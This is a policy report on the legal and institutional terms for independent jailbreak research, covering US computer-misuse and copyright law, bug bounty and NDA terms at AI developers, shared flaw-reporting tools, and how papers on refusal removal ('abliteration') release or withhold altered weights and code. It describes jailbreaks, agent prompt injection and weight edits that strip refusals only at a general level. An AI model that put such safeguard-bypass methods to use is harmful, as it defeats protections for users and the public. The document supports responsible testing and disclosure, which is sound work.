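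The closest match to the proposal came from HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations. It launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The protection covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls, so a company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model may be unable to authorise tests of the underlying model.

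HackerOne's customer guidance, *Safe Harbor*, explicitly covers tests of "safety bypasses", unlike IBM's wording. An organisation that adopts it cannot decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to accepted best practice. These terms give researchers much of what they asked for in 2024, but the commitments include no appeals process for suspended accounts, so the technical half of their proposal is still largely missing.

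It is also unclear which customers have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. New programmes include the older safe harbour for conventional security research by default, but customers have to select the AI version. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, and neither did CyberScoop's report. HackerOne listed Anthropic among its customers, but a customer may have adopted only the older safe harbour or neither. Programmes that adopt the AI version display a badge. Testers should look for it and also check which systems the programme covers, because adopting the safe harbour doesn't add any.

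OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly kept outside testing under their own control. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI vets applicants for its red-teaming network and commissions their work, and some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Such arrangements give clear permission to the chosen testers, but not to people whose research the company would rather not fund.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI protects some independent evaluators. Companies that sign it agree to give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally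 can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The code covers both parts of the 2024 proposal and shortens the wait before publication. But signing is voluntary, the commitment concerns only the most serious risks of the most advanced models, and each company selects evaluators by its own published criteria. The code probably doesn't protect a student who simply opens an account and starts testing.

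### US computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access its owner has authorised. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. A jailbreak tester has permission to use the service but not to use it in this way. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Misusing information they were entitled to obtain is not enough. The decision makes it harder to bring a claim against an account holder who only sends prompts. But the Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

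In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Act. Its definition, which Longpre and colleagues reproduce, requires researchers to access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, to take care to avoid harm, and to use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety. A researcher who checks whether a hospital's chatbot leaks patient records easily fits this definition, but one who studies whether the chatbot will write racist abuse fits it less well, because the abuse may do harm without being a security flaw. HackerOne asked the department how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

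The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so it does not stop a company from suing. Companies may take a broad view of what counts as hacking. When OpenAI tried to have a New York Times copyright lawsuit dismissed in 2024, it alleged that the newspaper had hacked its model while gathering evidence.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Researchers feared that this might also cover bypassing an AI model's safeguards, since the software behind the model may be under copyright. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

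In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry coalition, asked the Office to widen it to cover other harmful outputs. In an August filing, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) cited the open letter's many signatories as evidence of a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents, including an app developers' association and copyright owners' groups, called the request far too broad. Some added that terms of service restricted researchers, and that an exemption could not change a contract.

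The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with this last point. In its October 2024 recommendation, the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) called the research socially important and probably non-infringing, but advised against the exemption. Perlmutter reasoned that safeguards such as filters, hidden instructions and refusal training do not control access in the way the law requires, because people need nothing like a password to get an answer and an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through.

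Perlmutter doubted that a jailbreak would circumvent these safeguards even if they did control access. She found no evidence in the record that a service processes a jailbreak differently from any other prompt, or that the prompt removes or disables anything. The tester gets into trouble because of how the company interprets its terms of service. She was equally doubtful about fine-tuning, because refusal training is unlikely to be an effective access control if harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident.

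Perlmutter then looked for evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. Supporters cited a study whose authors had limited their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. Perlmutter accepted that the suspensions had hampered the research but saw no sign that section 1201 had. The same authors had tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any incident. She also found that Longpre and colleagues' paper gave no specific example of a project that section 1201 had stopped. The final rule (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024) gives the standard of proof as a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim must be more likely true than not. Perlmutter added that an exemption could backfire by implying that research outside its terms was illegal when it probably was not.

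The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed with the Register of Copyrights. It accepted that opening new accounts after a ban, or working around limits on the number of requests, does not violate section 1201. But it thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would circumvent an access control. It also gave more weight than she did to researchers' statements that the law discouraged them. The Library of Congress sided with the Register and left the exemption out of the rule of October 28, 2024 (Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, Bloomberg Law).

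Researchers lost the request but gained an official opinion that an ordinary jailbreak probably doesn't violate section 1201. Because the opinion is not a court ruling, a judge could prefer the other agency's view. Perlmutter also considered only models that people use through an online service, so her reasoning doesn't settle whether the section covers altering downloaded weights. She suggested that Congress might wish to act and invited researchers to bring evidence to the next proceeding, which is due to end in 2027. More signatures on a letter would probably not persuade the Office, but it might be persuaded by a record of planned studies that university lawyers had blocked specifically because of section 1201.

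### Content that is unlawful to produce

A company's promise not to sue testers does not make a crime legal. This matters little in many refusal tests, because the answers are dangerous but lawful to possess. Sexual images of children are the clearest exception. In the UK and the United States, making or possessing them is a crime, even if they are computer-generated and only look like photographs. A tester who got a model to produce one would commit the crime the safeguard is meant to prevent, whatever her reasons.

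Stopping before the model answers may not keep a tester within the law either. Longpre and colleagues warn that in some jurisdictions knowingly asking a model for certain content can be illegal, even as part of a test. They consider the risk greatest with systems that generate images or video, which now include many chatbots. Developers therefore cannot check one of their most important safeguards simply by trying to defeat it. They can search the training data for abuse material and measure how well the model refuses related requests that are lawful to send. Both methods are useful, but neither directly shows what the model would produce.

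In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can generate child abuse images. Authorised testers would not commit an offence by running these tests. The government also said it would bring experts together to design safeguards against leaks and to support the testers' wellbeing.

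This permission depends on who runs the test. A researcher outside the scheme could run the same test for the same reason and still commit a crime. The 2024 safe harbour proposal would instead give legal protection to anyone who follows the rules. For this material, the UK's narrower approach is easier to defend because the images are harmful in themselves, a few expert organisations can do the necessary work, and every additional tester means more copies to guard.

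US federal statutes on child sexual abuse images have no exception for safety testing. They provide a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This might help a person who came across the material by accident, but not one who set out to generate it. The Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't help either, because it concerns only computer-misuse law. The Hacking Policy Council mentioned synthetic child abuse material when it argued for the copyright exemption, but an exemption would not have changed the criminal law.

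Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, create safe harbours, which may have to be in statute to be reliable. Without a safe harbour, independent testers in the United States should leave such content out of their studies. If a model produces an illegal image during some other test, the tester should stop and get legal advice before copying it or sending it to anyone, including the developer.

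## Where a jailbreak can be reported, and on what terms

A researcher with permission to test a model still needs somewhere to send the findings. Jailbreaks are harder to report than ordinary security flaws, for which most large software companies publish a reporting address and many pay for good reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak, and that almost every programme required the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers including OpenAI. They know the system from the finder's side, and finders would gain from most of the changes they want.

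### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

Only one of OpenAI's three bounty programmes invites jailbreaks. Its security bounty pays for conventional flaws, such as a bug that exposes another user's data. In the rules as of November 2025, OpenAI told finders to send jailbreaks to a feedback form about model behaviour, because safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A year later the company raised the security rewards. An exceptional critical flaw now carries a base payment of up to $100,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

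In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks of abuse that don't count as security flaws. Much of it concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user. A typical finding would be text planted by an attacker that makes somebody's agent hand over private data at least half the time. The top reward is $7,500, according to Arghire of SecurityWeek. Jailbreaks are out of scope here too. OpenAI's examples are a model that uses rude language or returns information anyone could easily find with a search engine, and it is reasonable not to pay for those. But the exclusion also covers serious jailbreaks, unless OpenAI decides, case by case, that a flaw leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix.

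The programme that does accept jailbreaks is private. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing one for its newer models and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants send their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. They look for a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a fixed set of biological safety questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five questions and offered the full reward to the first person whose jailbreak got answers to all of them.

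Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) works in a similar way. Accepted participants get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the same classifiers as the company's latest release. A newer Anthropic programme has quite different terms. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again, it invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for that model through HackerOne and published a draft scale for grading their severity. The table lists the terms, using Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description for the cyber programme.

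| | OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Harms covered | Biological | Biological | Cybersecurity |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who judges severity | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| May the finder publish? | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
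| May the finder tell other developers? | Not clearly | Not clearly | Yes |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the two paid programmes cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but both companies mention only biology on their pages. Someone who gets a model to explain how to synthesise a nerve agent therefore has no paid programme designed for that finding. She might qualify if the same jailbreak works on the biological questions, but she can't try those until a company accepts her and she signs the agreement.

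They also write that a finder who stays outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak of this kind. That is too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for reporting universal jailbreaks about biological threats. How developers handle reports may matter more than whether they offer a form. Gleave has personal contacts at many developers, and in his experience developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act.

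### Google, Meta and xAI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. These programmes therefore pay nothing for a jailbreak, and their rules on grading and publication don't apply to it.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's bounty accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack that Google defines. A prompt that tricks a Google product into leaking someone's files, for example, might earn a reward. Google directs the fourth category, harmful content, to other channels, so a prompt that gets instructions for making a toxin would not earn one.

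Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's other channels. One lets users give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but the pair received no acknowledgement when they used it. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, which carries a warning that Google may take no action. Both let users flag a single response but leave no room to explain the method, so Google could block that response or retrain on it without learning anything about the jailbreak that produced it.

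xAI asks people to email reports about its models to a safety address, where a report from Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. For Meta they identify no route at all.

Google leaves jailbreaks out because it considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution to a problem that "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI's security rules give a similar reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides have a point. A fix for one jailbreak seldom removes the underlying weakness, so a company can't close a report on refusal as cleanly as one on a broken login page. But a partial fix still protects people, and a developer can't make one for a jailbreak it hasn't heard of. OpenAI also weakens the argument by paying $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, where it evidently thinks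 individual reports are worth having.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies may prefer not to answer reports for fear of liability. If a company keeps a record of a reported danger and somebody later comes to harm, the record could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of liability could deter developers from documenting risks. They also cite OpenAI's support for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, which OpenAI later retreated from. This shows that liability worries developers, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report because of it. A small or badly organised safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

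### Anthropic's two sets of terms

Anthropic's two programmes set different terms for disclosure. A finder who breaks Fable 5's cyber safeguards can tell Google that the technique may work on its models too, and can publish once she and Anthropic have agreed on a date. A finder who breaks the biological safeguards through the bounty must ask Anthropic's permission before disclosing the jailbreak to anyone outside the programme, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

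Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government had reportedly prompted the model's suspension because of its cyber abilities, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to show that it could handle reports about them. The timing supports this explanation, since Anthropic announced the programme in its post on Fable 5's return, alongside a severity scale that it hoped would let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms.

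Differences between the two fields may also have contributed. Security researchers are used to publishing, and many would refuse to take part on other terms. In its bounty for conventional security flaws, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to disclose what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. Disclosure also helps defenders more in cybersecurity, because the maker of a web server can repair a hole that a jailbroken model finds in it, whereas nobody can issue a patch for people's vulnerability to a pathogen.

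Anthropic gives participants in the biological programme its test questions and forbids them to reveal details of its classifiers. It could hardly share such material with strangers without some promise of secrecy.

These are good reasons to keep biological jailbreaks from the public, but not from other developers. If a technique gets pathogen instructions out of Claude and might also work on a competitor's model, the severity of the harm makes a private warning to that competitor more urgent. The open programme has the better rule on this point, and the case for it is stronger in biology.

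The open programme's one disadvantage is that it pays nothing. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has argued that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. A researcher with a strong cyber jailbreak can currently get credit for reporting it, but could make money from it only by acting dishonestly.

### What confidentiality agreements protect and what they suppress

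Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a working universal jailbreak should stay private until the developer has blocked it. An ordinary embargo would be enough for that, so the companies' agreements, which last indefinitely, need a further justification.

There is a reason to keep jailbreak prompts confidential even after the developer has marked the report as resolved. Variants may survive the fix and the same prompt may work on other models, so the full text can remain useful to an attacker long afterward. No fix makes the model's harmful answers safe to read. Test questions need protection for as long as the company uses them.

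The agreements cover much more than that. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without its consent, and the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme covered all findings and communications. Under either agreement, a participant would need the company's permission to tell a newspaper that in March she had defeated a model's biological safeguards on every test question, and that the company had taken ten weeks to respond. Her statement would embarrass the company and tell an attacker almost nothing, but it would tell a good deal to a hospital choosing a chatbot or a legislator deciding whether to require outside testing.

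An agreement without an end date also removes the deadline that coordinated disclosure depends on. Under OpenAI's security bounty, finders must wait for authorisation to publish, but the company aims to give it within 90 days. The biological programmes give finders no such date.

The confidentiality is also one-sided. Anthropic's terms allow the company to use, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely. It can therefore pass a universal jailbreak to OpenAI or Google without asking the finder, but the agreement stops the finder from making sure those companies are told. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally ambiguous whether a finder may tell other developers, but Anthropic's wording, read plainly, seems to forbid it. A finder who wants several companies to know should ask about this before she signs or submits anything, and get the answer in writing.

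Some potential testers object to the agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who complained about the GPT-5.5 bounty. One said that the subject was squarely within their interests but that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would agree to secrecy in order to tell an organisation about its faults. A few comments can't show how many capable testers stay away, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X. If people do this because they find the official terms unacceptable, the agreements contribute to the public disclosure they were meant to prevent.

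A company can reasonably ask people who find a jailbreak to keep prompts, outputs and test questions secret for years. Once it has had time to fix the problem, it has no comparable reason to stop them from saying that a safeguard failed, when it failed and how long the fix took.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals

In outline, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an NDA to cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a set period. Exceptions would let researchers notify governments and any other developer whose models have the same weakness. The agreement should also say who settles disputes over what counts as "high level", since a clever attacker can sometimes rebuild a technique from a general description.

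They would also make developers publish the rubric by which they grade jailbreaks, in enough detail for a specialist to judge whether a finding qualifies. At present one company may give its top grade to a finding that another considers minor. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the case would appear in published statistics. But a detailed biological rubric describes what a useful answer contains, which makes it partly a guide for attackers. Developers could avoid most of this problem by publishing the criteria and showing the questions and model answers only to the independent expert.

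Another proposal is for reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. When the essay appeared, OpenAI's biological bounty had been permanent for a month, and Anthropic's was already taking reports at any time. The larger gap is in the kinds of harm covered, because neither permanent bounty covers chemistry and Anthropic's cyber programme covers only one model.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house. It would receive reports from the public, check who the reporters are, and grade findings against a standard that all the developers helped write. It would tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that the developers contribute to, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix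 them.

A clearing house would stop developers from grading their own failures, provided that the developers who pay for it can't influence its grades. It would also be a new target for attackers, because it would hold unfixed jailbreaks for every leading model. It would need security at least as good as the developers' own, and could reduce the danger by deleting full prompts as soon as the affected companies have them.

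### Sharing between developers

If developers reliably told one another about jailbreaks, it would matter less that finders can't. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and their remedies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now provides such a channel through an information-sharing agreement it brokered among its member firms, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it.

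The second request is more important, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether a jailbreak that Anthropic pays for in May reaches OpenAI in May, in December or never. Competitors have a motive to withhold jailbreaks, because a rival that stays vulnerable makes their own model look safer. They also have a motive to share them, because a disaster involving one chatbot would bring regulation for all of them. A yearly count of jailbreaks sent and received would show which motive is stronger without revealing anything about the methods. Even perfect sharing among members would leave out firms that don't belong, such as a small company that releases open-weight models.

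### A standard report for flaws

Researchers have also tried to reduce the work of reporting. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors. The paper covers all flaws in general-purpose AI, from jailbreaks to bad mental health advice. According to the paper, a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, but many people who find flaws tell only one developer or nobody.

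One proposed standard report identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy that the behaviour violates. Tags help the recipient prioritise. If the flaw lies in a model's answers, the report should also include how often the bad answers appear. This is particularly useful for refusal, because "The jailbreak worked in 42 of 50 attempts" is far more informative than a screenshot of one success, which may have been luck.

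The instructions for reproducing a jailbreak are the dangerous part of the report. Keeping them in a separate attachment would be safer, because the rest of the report could then go to people who need to know about the flaw but don't need to reproduce it.

The paper also asks developers to set up their own reporting programmes that accept anonymous reports, let finders track repairs, and cover safety flaws as well as security flaws. A company that follows this advice could not exclude jailbreaks as a class. The paper also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports along the whole supply chain, including to firms that host models or build applications on them. For sensitive flaws, the centre would decide how long to wait before telling the public, and would consider requests for more time.

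### FLARE-AI and how far a shared report travels

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is a working version of part of this plan. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems belonged to developers, security agencies and databases of AI incidents. The audit found five recurring problems:

- Finders don't know the channels exist or how they work. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, 9 allow public disclosure, and 8 coordinate with other organisations.
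- Each system accepts different kinds of flaw and classifies them in its own way, so a finder must study the rules and may still be unsure.
- The forms ask for different things. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while one run by MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. Most forms record the model's name but not the version or how the finder reached it, which developers need to know.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on in a form that others can use, and there is little sign that developers share them with competitors.
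- Few systems warn finders that some evidence, such as sexual images of children, may be illegal to possess or send.

The count of nine systems that allow public disclosure overstates how free someone with a jailbreak is to publish it. The count includes OpenAI's security form, which doesn't accept jailbreaks. The comparison also doesn't list separately the private biological bounties, which have the strictest secrecy rules.

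FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system stops the report and directs her to the proper authorities. Otherwise she fills in at least six fields, or up to about thirty if she has time. The system produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the model she names. By default it keeps no copy, and she can download the report without sending it to anyone.

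This would save much effort. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. A finder should still check the suggested recipients, because they can include public incident databases as well as developers, and a database doesn't need the full text of an unfixed jailbreak.

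The most promising connection is with the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send a report to VINCE, the centre's platform for coordinating disclosure. Specialists review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the developers and other affected firms. They can also issue a public identification number and a notice, as they do for software. A finder usually tests one or two models, but the centre can look for the same weakness across many products, so its review could identify affected companies the finder hadn't considered.

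FLARE-AI launched with limited routing. The paper describes sending one report to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Zhu and colleagues said on 1 July 2026 that the demonstration version delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For every other recipient, it produced a file and a list of names. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to reading the reports they receive. The CERT Coordination Center also can't make a developer treat a jailbreak as a flaw if the developer's own rules exclude it.

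There is also no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. Security researchers tested early prototypes by filing real flaws they had found before, and their comments led to clearer terms and the option to answer "unknown". For now, a finder whose jailbreak works on four companies' models can use the tool to write one good report, but she should send it to each company herself and record when she did.

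## What published studies release and withhold

After reporting a flaw, or finding nobody to report it to, a researcher usually writes a paper. Readers need enough material to check the results, but some of that material could let others repeat the harm. Reporting programmes give little guidance on what to release, least of all for open-weight models, so researchers have mostly decided for themselves. Two surveys of neighbouring fields and the ethics statements of several refusal papers show what they decided.

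### Eighty papers on language-model security

Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology. They found the papers in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of the field's main conferences and journals, by searching for "security" together with the names of attacks. These included "adversarial" (altering an input to fool a model), "backdoor" (planting a hidden trigger in a model) and "inversion" (recovering private text from a model's internal data). Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

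They coded every paper by hand. To decide whether a paper discussed ethics, they looked for a dedicated section, then read the parts where researchers usually reflect on consequences, and finally searched the whole text for "ethic". They looked for misuse and coordinated disclosure in a similar way, and followed each link to code to see whether the files were there. They found that:

- 41 of the 80 papers had no discussion of ethics.
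- 37% mentioned that somebody could misuse the work.
- No paper reported that the researchers had told the affected developer before publishing.
- 36% came without usable code.

The 41 papers with no discussion of ethics are hard to excuse, because a single relevant passage was enough to count as one. The lack of reported disclosure to developers is easier to explain. Most of the researchers tested older models that anyone can download, where no hosted service needed fixing, and some may have written to a company without saying so. But Lent and colleagues found the same lack in papers on proprietary models, including OpenAI's, where a private report might have led to a fix. They advise researchers to contact developers 60 to 90 days before publication and to say in the paper that they did. They admit that this gets harder as studies grow. Someone has to take the time to write to each additional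 developer, whereas adding models to an experiment takes mainly computing power.

Several of the researchers who proposed defences claimed that their work carried no risk, but one group warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

The survey leaves out preprints, which researchers post online without peer review, although many papers on attacks appear only in that form. Lent and colleagues fear that practice is worse in preprints. Their search terms also didn't include "jailbreak" or "refusal". They estimate roughly that the sample covers a third of the security papers at the main ACL conferences, and that there are nearly 2,800 security papers across all venues. The figures therefore describe the wider field better than they describe refusal testing.

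### How builders of attack programs justify publishing

Happe and Cito reviewed 16 papers about 15 programs that use language models to break into computers. The papers discussed ethics for 13 of the 15 programs, though sometimes only briefly. One team wrote only a single sentence acknowledging that attackers could use its program, and that sentence was about securing the test setup. Only one paper mentioned an ethics board.

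The most common justification, in 60% of the papers, was that defenders must prepare for attackers who use language models. In 20%, the researchers said their program was too weak to matter in practice. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because a program too weak to help an attacker is a useful warning only if such programs will soon improve, and publishing the code helps them improve. Other researchers argued that attackers already use language models, that similar tools or papers already exist, or that the public should know what is possible.

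A paper meant to help defenders should contain something they can use, but only three papers offered concrete advice on detecting such attacks or fixing the weaknesses. About half described an isolated test environment, which mostly protects the researchers' own systems during the experiment and offers no protection once the code is public.

Ten of the 16 papers came with full code and prompts, three printed only example prompts, two offered material on request and one offered nothing. The full-release rate of 63% is almost the same as the 64% of papers with usable code in Lent and colleagues' survey. The samples are small and cover different subjects, but researchers who write more often about ethics don't seem to release less.

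### Four papers on removing refusal

Researchers often use the term "abliteration" for removing a model's refusal by editing its weights directly, without further training. Four papers reflect quite different views on what to do with the edited models.

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), Young compared ways of removing refusal from older and newer models and put most of his 46 altered models online. He had released models more selectively for an earlier paper, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025). For *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), Shi, Chen and Shen studied one large altered model that was already public and kept their code private. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues changed models' behaviour only while running them and said they had no new models to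 release.

| Paper | Altered models | Code | What the researchers kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, 2025 | Some public, where the original's licence is permissive; those with restrictive licences on request to verified researchers | Already public tools; he added settings and a record of the feature he removed from each model | Models with restrictive licences |
| Young, 2026 | 36 public, 5 behind a sign-in, 5 withheld | Public | The models' answers to harmful requests |
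| Shi and colleagues | One, public before the paper | Withheld | The prompts and measurements behind the edit |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | None | Public | Nothing stated |

The five models that Young withheld in 2026 are versions of Google's Gemma 2. Google's policy forbids attempts to get around safety filters, and he could not say whether it allowed him to share them, though he had already found someone else's refusal-removed version of the same model online. The five he released behind a sign-in page are versions of OLMo 2, the only original model in his study for which he found no refusal-removed version by anyone else. The OLMo 2 release therefore added the most to what people could already get. The sign-in page approves every request automatically, so it records who asked for the weights but, as Young says, doesn't limit who can obtain them.

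He guarded Gemma 2 more closely than OLMo 2 because of Gemma 2's licence, though marginal risk would have led him to do the reverse. He had a scientific reason to publish altered models, since some came out slightly different when he rebuilt them from the same settings on other hardware. Researchers who want to repeat his tests exactly, or try a defence against a fixed target, need his copies. But he could have sent those copies to verified researchers on request, as he offered to do in 2025 for models with restrictive licences.

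Shi and colleagues instead released their altered model and withheld their code. They reason that the code would help an attacker more because it would work on any model with a similar design, while the altered model is a single product. That is true of a skilled attacker who wants to alter another model. But someone who can't edit a model gets little from the code and a great deal from the finished weights, if they can rent enough computing power to run a 320-billion-parameter model.

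The paper also describes the altered model as already public. That is true, but the model is hosted in the Hugging Face account of OrcaRouter, whose research programme includes the paper. The paper may not have changed what was available, but someone at OrcaRouter had decided to release the model, and that decision needed its own justification.

### From refusal rates to altered weights

The artefacts from a refusal study differ in how directly a stranger could use them. The table lists them starting with the safest, on the assumption that they all come from the same model and concern the same dangerous subject.

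| Artefact | What it lets readers check | What it lets a stranger do |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate rates, such as "refused 58 of 300 requests" | Whether the conclusions follow from the totals | Find out which models refuse least |
| Redacted examples | Whether the requests and grades shown were reasonable | Very little, if the redaction hides the method and the dangerous details |
| Full outputs | Every grade, and whether each answer was accurate | Read the dangerous answers without running a model |
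| Working prompts | Whether the failure happens again | Get answers that the study never asked for, until the developer blocks the prompt |
| Code | The whole procedure, including on other models | Repeat the attack on new models, given some skill and hardware |
| Altered weights | The exact results, and tests nobody thought of at the time | Ask anything, for as long as copies exist |

Aggregate rates are the least risky to publish, but they hide most of the ways a study can go wrong. If a paper reports 58 refusals, readers can't tell whether the grader mistook a warning at the top of a harmful answer for a refusal. Young's 2026 release also gives the grade of every answer, but not its text. Readers can recompute all his totals and see which requests each model refused, but they can't tell from the labels whether an individual grade was right. This matters because he used an automatic grader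 that nobody had compared with human judgement on altered models.

Redacted examples can fill part of this gap. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) includes redacted and aggregated material but omits its full set of prompts, which could help people build systems that draw invasive conclusions about others. A refusal study could print the request and the first harmless sentence of the answer. However, the researchers choose the examples, so readers should treat them as illustrations, not a representative sample.

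Full outputs let readers check the grading properly, but it is hard to judge which answers are safe to print, since an answer with a serious mistake may look harmless. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that makes a model give false answers to hazardous requests after someone has removed its refusal. By the study's own assessment, 8.8% of 1,408 deliberately falsified answers could still increase the hazard. Russinovich notes that a false answer can contain parts of a real procedure, and he withheld the sensitive answers.

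Withholding a model's answers achieves less if the model is public. Anyone can download one of Young's 36 openly available models and give it the same published requests. Withholding the answers was still worth doing because it protects against people who would read a dangerous document but not run a model, though this protection is small compared with the effect of releasing the weights.

Researchers can publish code that measures refusal, a testing tool, without publishing code that removes it, an attack tool. They should consider doing so whenever a paper's claims are mainly about refusal rates.

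Shi and colleagues acknowledge that keeping their attack code private makes their work harder to repeat. Anyone who wants to repeat it has to rebuild the procedure from a written description, and few people will bother. Giving the code to reviewers or an independent laboratory could reduce this problem. Shi and colleagues also concede that the engineering details in their description make the attack easier to repeat, but argue that people who audit models need the same details.

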